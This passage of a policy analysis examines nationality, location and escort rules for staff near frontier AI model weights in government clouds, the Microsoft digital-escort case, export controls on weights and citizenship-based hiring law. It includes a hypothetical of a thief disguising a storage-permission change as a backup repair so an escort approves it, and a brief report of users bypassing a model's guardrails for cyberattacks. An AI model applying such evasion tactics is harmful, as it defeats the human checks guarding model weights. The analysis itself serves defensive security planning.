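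The statements are technically consistent, since every citizen is a U.S. person, but only the citizens-only version excludes green card holders. A customer or developer that cares about the difference should have the contract specify which rule applies. "On US soil" adds a location rule that is stricter than Congress's, because it excludes an American working from London as well as one working from Shanghai.

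The U.S.-person wording goes back to GovCloud's origins, years before frontier models existed. AWS said in its launch announcement that it had built the region for data covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which allow only U.S. persons to have physical and logical access. AWS had customers such as weapons manufacturers in mind.

"Administered", "maintained" and "managed" describe running the region, not writing its software or designing its hardware. Annapurna Labs, a chip company founded in Israel that Amazon bought in 2015, developed much of the Nitro hardware that separates customers from AWS's own staff, and it still has engineers there. A citizens-only region therefore depends on the work of many people who would not be eligible to operate it, though it would be absurd to rebuild all of AWS with American labour to avoid this.

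Microsoft promises that only "screened US persons" will have potential access to Azure Government systems that process customer data. This matches the IL4 and IL5 rule and is looser than AWS's citizens-only promise. In the past, Microsoft used engineers in China who worked through American escorts, which showed that it had interpreted "access" more narrowly than many of its customers assumed.

Microsoft and AWS both host OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna in their government regions. A green card holder could qualify to help run the copies at Microsoft but not those at AWS, although the weights are equally valuable to a thief.

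Google takes a different approach with Assured Workloads, a set of controls that a customer applies to part of Google's ordinary cloud by choosing a package that suits the rules it must follow. The packages for IL4, IL5 and arms data restrict Google's support staff to U.S. persons in the United States, while some lighter packages require only background checks or a particular location. These staffing restrictions apply to the customer's data, but Gemini's weights belong to Google, which also uses them to serve everyone else. The strictest package therefore gives a customer's prompts better protection but probably changes very little about who can access the model.

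### Europe's mirror image

AWS has made almost the same promise in Europe, with the nationalities reversed. In January 2026 it opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Germany and kept it separate from its other regions. EU residents, some of whom are not EU citizens, run it, and AWS has said it will gradually move to a team made up only of EU citizens located in the EU.

European customers worry mainly about the United States. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. In June 2025, the legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never reach US authorities without France's agreement.

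The shift from requiring EU residency to requiring EU citizenship makes sense given the fear of US legal pressure on staff. An American engineer living in Munich is an EU resident, but a US court may still be able to pressure the engineer through property, family or a future trip home. Requiring EU citizenship excludes most people in this position, though it would still admit a dual German-American citizen.

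The staffing rule does much less to reduce the risk from the American parent company. Amazon still owns the European cloud, and a court order to Amazon applies no matter who is on shift in Germany. AWS has tried to limit this risk by setting up local companies under German law, run by EU citizens. At IL6, facility clearances address the equivalent risk.

Like the American rule, the European rule is therefore meant to keep a foreign government away from local data. It is less clear how either rule helps an American developer that places weights in both clouds. Americans would run one copy and Europeans the other, with each region excluding most of the other's staff, and a thief would need to recruit only one person from either group.

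### Compulsion and relatives at home

The best argument for nationality rules is that a government has power over its citizens and residents, whatever their character. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. Security experts told ProPublica that Chinese law also gives officials broad authority to collect data. An honest engineer in Shanghai may have no lawful way to refuse a demand from officials and no safe way to warn an employer about it.

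A background investigation may find nothing wrong with such a person, but nationality and location at least indicate which governments can apply the pressure.

A government has the most power over people inside its borders, where police can detain them, seize their devices and stop them from leaving. A ban on access from China or Russia is therefore easy to justify regardless of the engineer's nationality, and it causes relatively little disruption because a provider can move the work elsewhere.

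A government has less power over a citizen who lives abroad, but it can still refuse to renew a passport, threaten to prosecute, or wait for the person's next visit home. It can also target relatives. In a case tried in federal court in Brooklyn in 2023, people working for the Chinese government had flown a man's elderly father from China to New Jersey to press the son to return.

Threats against relatives abroad can still work after someone changes citizenship. A naturalised American engineer with parents in Wuhan may be easier to coerce than a Chinese engineer whose whole family lives in California, yet a citizens-only rule admits the first and rejects the second. An investigator who asks both engineers about their families is more likely to judge the risk correctly, but this takes several months and leads to some inconsistency between cases.

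### Who remains for recruiters

An intelligence service that can't place its own citizen near the weights can recruit someone else by offering money, appealing to a grievance or finding a person who sympathises with its cause. A nationality rule may still help, because approaching a stranger is riskier for the service than instructing a person it already controls. But the service will still want the weights, and if a frontier model is its top priority, it can take the extra time that recruitment requires.

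Restricting hiring by nationality also excludes skilled researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank that was part of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, traced the careers of researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those in roughly the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Where someone earned a first degree doesn't establish their current citizenship, and many of these researchers have presumably since become U.S. persons. Even so, a developer that adopted a citizens-only rule for everyone near its weights would lose a large part of its research staff.

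Nationality rules are less of a burden for a cloud provider. Running storage and replacing failed machines takes skill, but AWS has staffed GovCloud with citizens since 2011, and the serving machines for Bedrock need few people to maintain them. A U.S.-person rule is also less restrictive, because a foreign researcher can qualify by getting a green card. However, Indian and Chinese applicants, who make up much of the field's foreign talent, can wait many years for one, so even this rule would affect them most. Discrimination law also limits how far employers can go beyond what a government contract requires.

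The other objection is that a passport reveals very little about its holder. It doesn't show whether someone has a brother in prison in Iran, owes money to a foreign business partner or left Russia because they hated its government. Some refugees have among the strongest reasons to resist the intelligence service of the country they fled. A U.S.-person rule admits refugees, while a citizens-only rule excludes them until they naturalise.

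A document check also fails if the documents belong to someone else. North Korean IT workers have won remote jobs at American companies using stolen American identities. On paper, such an applicant is a citizen living in the United States and satisfies all four rules.

### Counting spies by birthplace and clearance

The Pentagon's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has tracked espionage by Americans for decades. Its 2017 study by Katherine Herbig, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, draws on open sources to cover 209 people, grouped by whether their spying began before 1980, during the 1980s, or from 1990 onwards. The study includes classic espionage for a foreign power, leaks, economic espionage, illegal exports and acting as a foreign government's agent.

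All the subjects of Herbig's previous edition, published in 2008, were American citizens. Of those whose cases began in 1990 or later, 65% were born in the United States and 35% had naturalised, although naturalised citizens made up well under a tenth of the citizen population. This group was also more likely than earlier spies to have foreign ties and to act out of divided loyalties.

Both sides of the argument can use these figures. The share of known spies with foreign ties is too high to dismiss as chance. But that edition covers only American citizens, so a citizens-only rule would have stopped none of the spies in it, and the figures can't show how many foreign spies such rules kept out.

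Herbig also found that 37% of those who began spying in 1990 or later had no security clearance, so most of the others had passed a government investigation and still spied. The share without clearances shows that uncleared staff, whom the rules allow at IL4 and IL5, can also do serious damage.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has a larger dataset that includes foreigners. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), Alex Nowrasteh identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019:

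| Birthplace | People | Share | Annual chance of being an identified spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 583 | 39.3% | 1 in 13.1 million |
| Abroad | 890 | 59.9% | 1 in 2.2 million |
| Unknown | 12 | 0.8% | Not calculated |

On these figures, a foreign-born resident was about six times as likely as a native-born one to be identified as a spy, though the risk was tiny for both. These rates cover whole populations, including children and pensioners, whom no intelligence service would try to recruit. An engineer who can copy a frontier model is a far more attractive target, and nobody has measured the rate for people in that position.

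Nowrasteh grouped people by birthplace, but nationality rules depend on present status. His foreign-born group includes visa holders, green card holders and naturalised citizens, and a citizens-only rule would admit the naturalised citizens. He also defined espionage broadly enough to include illegal weapons exports, which is probably why Mexico ranks among the top five countries of birth. Companies were the victims in only about 16% of his cases, whereas stealing model weights from a cloud would usually be a crime against a company.

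A more serious flaw is that Herbig and Nowrasteh could both count only identified spies. Investigators find more spies in the groups they watch most closely. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative concentrated on people with links to China, and the department ended it after complaints that it treated them unfairly. This kind of attention would raise the foreign-born share of known cases, while native-born spies who were watched less closely may be missing from both datasets. The sixfold difference could therefore be too high, though uneven policing seems unlikely to explain all of it.

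A newer list from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has the same problem and a narrower scope. By 2023 it included 224 publicly reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. About a tenth of those with a known culprit involved people who weren't Chinese, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. The list includes many hacking operations run from China, which no staffing rule could prevent. It also covers only cases that China sponsored, so it can't show how likely a Chinese citizen is to spy.

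The data modestly support paying extra attention to foreign ties. They give little support to treating citizenship as sufficient, since known spies include hundreds of native-born Americans. The location rule has the best argument behind it, but the statistics can't test it because none of these datasets compares people by where they were working when they were recruited.

### A law that starts from the weights

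Congress ordered the Defense Secretary to write a security framework for AI systems that the Pentagon acquires. The order is in Section 1513 of the December 2025 defence law, which appears as a note in the U.S. Code's *Defense Information Assurance Program*. The section expressly covers model weights and requires security in proportion to the harm that would follow if someone stole or tampered with the technology, whereas Impact Levels depend on the government's data.

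Section 1513 contains no nationality rule. It lists insider threats under the Pentagon's own workforce and lets the Secretary decide what contractors must do about insider threats among their staff. For the most capable systems, contractors are to provide protection similar to that of national security systems. DISA already places unclassified national security systems at IL5, where U.S. persons may work, so even this standard wouldn't necessarily require staff to be citizens.

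The requirements will apply to companies that develop, store or host these systems under a Pentagon agreement, so they could cover a developer's own offices, where DISA's nationality limits don't apply. The Secretary must also consider the harm of slowing AI development. That makes a citizens-only rule for research staff hard to justify, but a location rule, or a U.S.-person rule for the few people who can copy a model's full weights, would slow development much less.

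## Foreign engineers working under escort

For about a decade, engineers in China helped Microsoft maintain Pentagon cloud systems at IL4 and IL5, which only U.S. persons may access. Microsoft got around the rule through escorted access, in which an authorized person supervises someone who may not act alone. Its "digital escorts" were U.S. citizens with security clearances who typed the engineers' commands into the government's systems. ProPublica revealed the arrangement in July 2025.

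ProPublica's reporting is about government data and doesn't connect any escorted session to model weights. The case is still relevant here because it is a good test of whether one person can safely supervise another's work in a cloud, and Azure Government now holds copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

### Why Microsoft used escorts

Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who took the idea of escorts to federal officials, told ProPublica that the Pentagon had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain its cloud. Crowley considered this a nonstarter because the labour costs would have made moving to the cloud too expensive for the government. He called escorts "the path of least resistance". Microsoft began using them around the time it won FedRAMP authorisation for high-impact data in June 2016.

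Crowley also argued that the government already relied on foreign programmers. He once asked a FedRAMP official whether only US citizens had worked on another supplier's product, and the official couldn't say. His point is fair, and it also applies to the hardware and software underneath AWS GovCloud. But a supplier can review and test a product before releasing it, while an escorted command runs on a live government system as soon as the escort enters it.

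Escorting was an old idea from physical maintenance. Under NIST's guidelines, maintenance workers who lacked clearances or weren't US citizens needed an escort who was fully cleared and "technically qualified". Microsoft kept the clearance requirement, but its escorts often lacked the technical qualifications.

### One support request

A typical request went through these steps:

1. A Microsoft cloud product needed work, such as a firewall update or a search through the logs for the cause of a fault.
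2. An engineer in China filed a ticket to take on the job.
3. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket and met the engineer on Microsoft Teams, a video-conferencing service.
4. The engineer briefly described the job and sent the commands.
5. The escort pasted the commands into the federal cloud, with limited inspection.

The arrangement depended on the escort noticing a harmful command at the last step. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that if someone ran a malicious script called "fix_servers.sh", escorts "would have no idea". An escort who was still doing the job said, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

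The hiring criteria help explain this. In January 2025 Insight Global, a staffing contractor, advertised an escort job starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, and particular technical skills were listed as "highly preferred" or "nice to have". Insight Global said it checked applicants' technical abilities and trained the people it hired. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft staff in China. The escort told ProPublica that the work varied too widely to learn on the job.

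Paying escorts more would have helped only to a limited extent. According to Erickson, only the people who work on a particular Microsoft service know enough to repair it, which is why the company needed the engineers in China. An escort will therefore nearly always know less than the engineer. It is more realistic to expect escorts to recognise the kinds of command that could do serious harm, which many of these escorts couldn't do.

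Microsoft had other safeguards. A review process called Lockbox, which involved an employee in the United States, checked whether a request was safe. The company also kept audit logs and ran automated code reviews. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort system, said these controls left minimal risk. That claim is hard to test because Microsoft wouldn't explain how Lockbox worked. The escort expected that someone would eventually catch an attack but had "no idea" whether they would catch it before it did damage.

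### No theft shown

Nobody has publicly shown that an escorted engineer stole data or sabotaged a system. ProPublica wrote that it was difficult to know whether any of them had carried out an attack. A federal review board investigated the 2023 breach in which Chinese hackers took about 60,000 State Department emails from Microsoft's cloud, and its report didn't mention escorts. Two former members told ProPublica they couldn't recall the board ever discussing the use of escorts.

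ProPublica reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth opened an investigation in August 2025 into, among other things, whether the engineers had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about". The Pentagon gave ProPublica no update that December. In March 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General began its audit of access by contractors in countries of concern. Neither inquiry appears to have produced public findings.

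The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that the arrangement was safe, because the escorts watching each session often couldn't interpret what they saw. The case shows that the control was weak, but we don't know whether China or anyone else exploited it.

### What Microsoft disclosed

Microsoft has maintained that it told the government about escorting and that the government approved it. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that the company submitted to DISA in February 2025. A few paragraphs about two-thirds of the way through, headed "Escorted Access," describe how a screened operator accompanies "non-screened personnel" who request access to Azure Government.

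The plan doesn't mention China or that these unscreened people include foreign citizens working abroad. It also leaves out that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. Microsoft therefore disclosed that it used escorts, but not the facts that would have led an official to object. DISA reviewed and accepted the plan.

An outside assessor was supposed to provide a further check. Microsoft paid Kratos to do the assessment, as FedRAMP's rules allow. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos said its job was to determine whether security controls "are documented accurately", but it wouldn't say whether Microsoft's were. It rejected a former Microsoft employee's charge that Microsoft was paying for the outcome it wanted.

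DISA had also received a direct warning from Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, who complained to a Pentagon hotline in 2024. DISA's inspector general took sworn testimony from him and interviewed three other people, then closed the case and referred the information to DISA's management. A year later, a DISA spokesman told ProPublica that "literally no one seems to know anything about this".

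An AI developer that relies on a cloud provider's government authorisation could make the same mistake as DISA. It should ask for the work location, employer and citizenship of everyone who can cause a command to run, including anyone who only dictates it.

Microsoft used a similar arrangement for civilian agencies. ProPublica found that staff in China had helped maintain Microsoft's Government Community Cloud, which parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments used for sensitive unclassified work. Microsoft said it had also disclosed the use of escorts for this cloud, but wouldn't say whether its documents mentioned China. FedRAMP has no nationality limit, so the practice may not have conflicted with any citizenship rule in its baseline.

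Among Microsoft's competitors, Google's public sector business told ProPublica that it had no digital escort programme, Oracle said it used no Chinese support for federal customers, and AWS said it "does not use personnel in China to support federal contracts". None of these statements covers commercial regions.

### From a withdrawal to a legal ban

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems within days of the first report, and soon indicated it would do the same for civilian agencies. Hegseth ordered a two-week review of the Pentagon's cloud services, according to Edwards (2025), and wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access Pentagon systems.

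In August the Pentagon told ProPublica that escorted foreigners might still be an acceptable risk for "infrastructure support", depending on their country of origin, if they could only view systems and not operate them. That month it also sent Microsoft a letter of concern over a "breach of trust", a milder step than a cure notice, which can lead to the termination of a contract. MeriTalk reported that Hegseth had announced an end to support from Chinese nationals.

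The Pentagon's September 2025 guide barred people from adversarial countries but still let other foreigners work under escort. ProPublica reported that the guide required escorts to be technically qualified in the system they were giving access to. Cloud providers also had to log each command, along with the identity and country of origin of both the escort and the engineer. These rules addressed the skills gap, but the Pentagon would still need someone to test whether an escort was qualified.

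Congress followed that December with the ban in Section 1692 of the defence act for fiscal 2026. Accounts differ on whether the ban depends on citizenship or location, but two more details suggest location. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* describes a ban on "individuals in covered nations". GovWin IQ gives the final title as a prohibition on access by "Certain Individuals", whereas the heading of Stefanik's proposal referred to citizenship.

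Under either reading, the law closes the gap Microsoft had used. The company had stressed that its foreign engineers had "no direct access" to customer systems, and DISA had said the same. According to ProPublica, Section 1692 also covers indirect access. In Stefanik's proposal, indirect access included learning about a system's configuration, network layout or security controls. An engineer in Shanghai who diagnosed a fault for an escort in Virginia would almost certainly have learned some of this.

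DISA's June 2026 guide goes further, at least as InfusionPoints reads it. The guide allows escorts for cleaners, delivery workers, inspectors and maintenance staff who need to enter a building but have no electronic access. Anyone who can log in, run commands, view protected information or provide technical support must meet the personnel requirements themselves. InfusionPoints concludes that escorting is no longer "an alternative staffing model for electronic support".

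The table shows how each step affected an escorted engineer in China and one in India, where Microsoft also has staff:

| Date | Step | Engineer in China | Engineer in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Microsoft's withdrawal | Stopped | Not addressed |
| September 2025 | Pentagon guide | Barred | Allowed with a qualified escort and detailed logs |
| December 2025 | Section 1692, read as a location ban | Barred by law | Not covered |
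| June 2026 | New guide, as InfusionPoints reads it | Barred | An escort is no longer enough |

If InfusionPoints is right, the June guide ends digital escorting at IL4 and IL5 for every engineer who isn't a U.S. person. Providers that have agreed on interim access with officials may still be using digital escorting.

Congress also required the Pentagon to brief its defence committees on the changes by June 2026 and annually for three years afterwards. The briefings are to cover security incidents and how well the controls work. If the committees release any of this information, the public could eventually have better evidence than it has now.

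### Supervising work near model weights

Escorted engineers who can only watch a shared screen pose much less risk to model weights than to government documents, because they can photograph a secret memo but not several terabytes of numbers. They may still learn where the weights are stored and how the provider protects them. The greater danger is that an escort will run an engineer's command without understanding it.

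Suppose an engineer asks an escort to copy the weights to an outside account. The transfer would take some time, and a reasonably capable escort might notice the destination and stop it. A smarter thief would ask for a one-line change to a storage permission and describe it as a repair to a failed backup. The session would end normally, and an accomplice could copy the weights that night. To prevent this, the escort would have to know which account the change gave access to and why that account shouldn't have it.

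According to Erickson, escorts could already end a session and file a report if they suspected something. But they often lacked the knowledge to recognize suspicious activity. Giving escorts more authority without more expertise will probably help little, and an expert escort isn't much use either if they feel unable to delay an urgent repair.

Erickson also said that an escort doesn't prevent bad acts but "just allows for there to be a recording and a witness". This is useful if an engineer breaks a firewall, because someone can read the log and reverse the change, but far less useful once someone has copied the weights.

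A provider that still needs outside help near stored weights could choose escorts from the team that runs the storage, and let them enter only commands from a short list that engineers have checked in advance. The system should require a second qualified engineer to approve any command that reads the weights or changes who can read them. These controls would make some repairs slower and more expensive, but few repairs should require anyone to read the weights.

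Escorts are better suited to physical work, where the June guide still allows them. An escort doesn't need to be a programmer to keep a cleaner away from the machines or to count the drives a technician brings in and takes out. However, if the technician opens a server, the escort needs to know what belongs inside it.

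## Export controls and employment law

The U.S.-person limit at IL4 and IL5 comes from export law, which controls who may receive sensitive American technology. A company can break this law without sending anything abroad, because giving a controlled file to a foreign engineer in Seattle counts as an export to the engineer's country, known as a deemed export.

No entry on the US export control lists now covers frontier model weights by name. An employer that rejects job applicants because of their citizenship may break federal law on hiring discrimination, unless the government requires the restriction.

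### Two tests of nationality

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial technology, including technology with military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related technical data.

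Neither regime treats U.S. persons as foreign. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the EAR's rule covers everyone else in the country, from tourists to researchers.

A foreign engineer's nationality determines which country the export counts as going to, and so whether the company needs a licence. Under the EAR, BIS looks at the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US regulations, the export counts as going to every country where the engineer has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency.

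Suppose an engineer born in Shanghai moved to Toronto and lost Chinese citizenship on becoming a Canadian citizen. The engineer now works in Seattle on a temporary visa and asks for access to two folders, one controlled by the EAR and the other by ITAR.

For the EAR folder, the company only has to check whether it could send the files to Canada, and it can send most commercial technology there without a licence. For the ITAR folder, granting access would count as exporting to both Canada and China. US policy is to refuse arms exports to China, so the company would almost certainly have to deny access.

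The answers change as the engineer's status does:

| Engineer's status | EAR: export to | ITAR: export to |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a US work visa | China | China |
| Becomes Canadian, loses Chinese citizenship | Canada | China and Canada |
| Then gains permanent residency in Britain | Britain | China, Canada and Britain |
| Then gets a US green card | No deemed export | No deemed export |

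The British row follows from BIS's general policy, described in another of its FAQs, that a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency governs. This makes the EAR test easy to apply, but a new passport can change the result even if nothing else about the engineer has changed. The ITAR test prevents this, but it treats someone who left China at the age of three like someone who left last year. Neither test considers relatives abroad.

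Both regimes also apply only when information is actually released. The agencies hold that a foreign engineer who could open a file but never does has not received an export. This is reasonable for ordinary compliance, since otherwise a foreign system administrator's access alone would be a violation. It leaves a gap for model weights, because security teams need to limit who could copy the file before anyone does.

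### Encrypted copies abroad

Cloud companies routinely keep backups in other countries. Since 2016, the EAR has allowed companies to send or store properly encrypted data abroad without treating this as an export, and ITAR has done the same since 2020.

BIS sets four conditions in section 734.18 of the EAR. The data must be unclassified and protected by end-to-end encryption. The encryption must meet a federal standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successors, or be at least as effective. The company must not intentionally store the data in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

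Section 120.54 of ITAR, published in the eCFR, is very similar. Alternative encryption must be at least as strong as AES-128, according to a comparison on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles. Companies also must not intentionally send the data to anyone in a barred country. Data that passes through such a country on the internet doesn't count as stored there.

Under these rules, data is encrypted "end-to-end" only if it stays encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient and no third party receives the means of decrypting it. A company that gives a foreign person the key, knowing that this will reveal the data, is treated as if it had handed over the data itself.

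Suppose model weights were export-controlled, and Anthropic encrypted a copy in California, kept the key there and stored the encrypted file in an AWS data centre in Frankfurt. This would probably qualify, because AWS couldn't read the file.

Serving the model from Frankfurt is different because the machines there must decrypt the weights to answer a prompt. On Bedrock, AWS's systems do this without anyone from Anthropic present. If AWS is a third party, it has the means of decryption, so the arrangement fails the test. If AWS is the intended recipient, the encryption protects the file in transit, but Anthropic has still exported the weights to AWS in Germany.

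The best counterargument is that software decrypts the weights inside the chip and no person sees them. This could help a provider show that it hasn't released anything to a foreign engineer, especially if the hardware gives the key only to approved software. The argument probably fails for the Frankfurt copy, because sending technology out of the country is an export whether or not anyone looks at it. Both provisions also cover only "sending, taking, or storing" data, not running a model.

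The encryption provisions are useful for backups and transfers, but probably not for a model in service. They also would not help in a U.S. cloud region, where the weights never cross a border and the legal question is which staff can read them.

### A control on weights that nobody enforced

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the government tried to control weights directly. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added ECCN 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. This entry covered the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

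A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each training token. A model with a trillion parameters, all of them active, would therefore cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations at roughly 17 trillion tokens. BIS chose this threshold because developers had already stored the weights of smaller models around the world.

BIS required a licence to export covered weights to any country. It planned to refuse most applications, except for 18 listed US partners, such as Britain, Japan and Germany. Companies headquartered in the US or a partner country could use an exception to place weights in most of the world if the recipient adopted certain security measures. The exception didn't cover arms-embargoed countries or Macau.

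BIS justified this strictness on the grounds that a single diversion could be permanent. But it exempted published weights and also closed models weaker than the best open one, since a thief would have little reason to steal a model worse than one available for free. It also placed no new limits on using a model through an API, which lets customers send prompts and get answers.

The rule did much less about insiders. Its worldwide licence requirement didn't apply to deemed exports to people employed by companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country. A Chinese citizen on a work visa at Anthropic or AWS could have worked with unencrypted weights without a licence under this control. BIS was mainly concerned with where companies put the weights and who owned those companies.

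Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect, though Commerce was acting as if it were not. GAO also concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

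BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which noted that nobody had ever enforced the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that the changes removed ECCN 4E091. The changes took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

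The new rule replaces the old framework and concentrates on chips. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS's main category of advanced chips includes any chip rated at 4,800 units or more, and 2,500 chips at that rating would reach the limit. Running one copy of a stolen model would take far fewer chips, so the rule may hinder a rival from training its own model but does little to stop it from running a stolen one.

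### Eighteen days in June

The Diffusion Rule exempted most developers' staff, but the Commerce Department briefly imposed a much stricter rule on Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June 2026 that required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models.

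HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes Fable 5 as essentially Mythos with safety guardrails for public use. Commerce acted after reports that users could bypass those guardrails and use the model for cyberattacks, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a given activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent chip exporters such letters fairly regularly, but usually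 about specific customers. Applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

On 26 June Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown found no equivalent exemption for Fable 5. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the administration lifted the limits on both models on 30 June. US law therefore barred Anthropic's own foreign staff from Mythos 5 for two weeks and from Fable 5 for 18 days unless they had a licence.

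Mayer Brown doubts that Commerce had the authority to impose these restrictions. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify one. Commerce also relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for restricting Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

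The firm also objects that Commerce treated sending prompts to a model as receiving an export. BIS had issued three opinions to the contrary, in 2009, 2011 and 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS's position was that foreigners could use software on an American server as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The November rule narrows this position but doesn't abandon it.

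This last objection is strong for a customer in Toronto who sees only the model's answers, but much weaker for an engineer who can open the weight file, because that engineer could receive the weights themselves, which BIS had classified as technology in 2025. If Commerce ever wants a nationality rule for staff who can access the weights, an order limited to those staff would be easier to defend.

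### What applies in late 2026

With ECCN 4E091 gone, the general export rules apply to weights. Unlisted commercial items usually need a licence only for embargoed countries, blacklisted recipients and prohibited uses, such as work for Chinese military intelligence. An American developer therefore still faces limits on where it can send its weights, but it usually needs no licence to let a foreign researcher in California work with them.

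There are two exceptions. A model trained on weapons data could reproduce some of that data, so its weights might come under ITAR, though those of a general-purpose model probably wouldn't. Commerce could also send another letter to any developer at any time and give that developer 90 minutes to comply.

Congress may add to these powers. The Remote Access Security Act, still pending at the end of June 2026, would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is fair, though legislators sometimes write a law only to settle a dispute. Either way, the bill concerns the use of controlled technology from a distance, and an insider who copies weights onto a drive doesn't need remote access.

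### Limits on hiring by citizenship

A developer that admits only U.S. citizens to the team handling its weights, as a precaution, could violate 8 U.S.C. 1324b. The law forbids employers with more than three employees from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire, fire or recruit. It protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most green card holders, but not people on temporary work visas.

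Employers may discriminate by citizenship status where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. The Attorney General can also approve a restriction as essential for doing business with the government. A company can't restrict a job to citizens just because it believes they are safer.

Export law rarely requires employers to hire only citizens, because BIS takes its definition of a protected immigrant from the law that limits citizenship discrimination in hiring. A refugee whom an employer may not reject for lacking citizenship can therefore also see controlled technology without a licence.

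Green card holders who don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible lose their protection under the hiring law, 1324b, but export law still doesn't count them as foreign. An employer could refuse to hire them without breaking 1324b, but couldn't truthfully give export controls as the reason.

In guidance published in April 2023, the Justice Department told employers that export rules do not justify reserving jobs for U.S. citizens. Employers may ask about a worker's citizenship or immigration status to find out whether they need an export licence, but they should keep this separate from the standard check that the person may work in the United States.

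General Motors settled with the department the same month and paid $365,000. As part of its export checks, it had required green card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. The requirement served little purpose even for export compliance, because the deemed-export rule does not apply to green card holders.

Clifford Chance, a law firm, made a different mistake and paid $132,000 in 2018. When staffing a review of documents containing ITAR data, it excluded non-citizens and Americans with a second citizenship. Under ITAR, a second citizenship matters only for people who aren't U.S. persons.

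Either fine would be small for a frontier developer, which could lose far more if someone stole a model. But a settlement can also require training and monitoring and attract bad publicity, and a company that relies on immigrant researchers has good reason to avoid a reputation for rejecting them.

Enforcement also depends on who is in office. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, alleging that it discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and refused to hire them. SpaceX had cited export law. The department dropped the case in February 2025, before any court ruled on whether SpaceX had broken the law. The law hasn't changed, so a company that adopts a citizens-only policy today could be sued under a different administration in a few years.

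### What a developer can require without a government contract

The kind of nationality rule matters as much here as it does for security. This is roughly how each one fares when a company uses it to choose staff in the United States:

| Rule | Developer's own commercial systems | Where a government contract requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | Generally illegal | Allowed |
| U.S. persons only | Allowed by 1324b, with some risk under other laws | Allowed |
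| No citizens of named countries | High risk of national-origin discrimination | Depends on the wording and the legal basis |
| Nobody located in named countries | Generally allowed | Allowed |

Section 1324b allows a U.S.-person rule to exclude people on work visas because it doesn't protect them from discrimination by citizenship status. Employers can still face lawsuits, since some courts have let visa holders sue under Section 1981, an older civil rights law. A location rule is easier to defend because it applies equally to American and Chinese citizens who want to log in from Shanghai.

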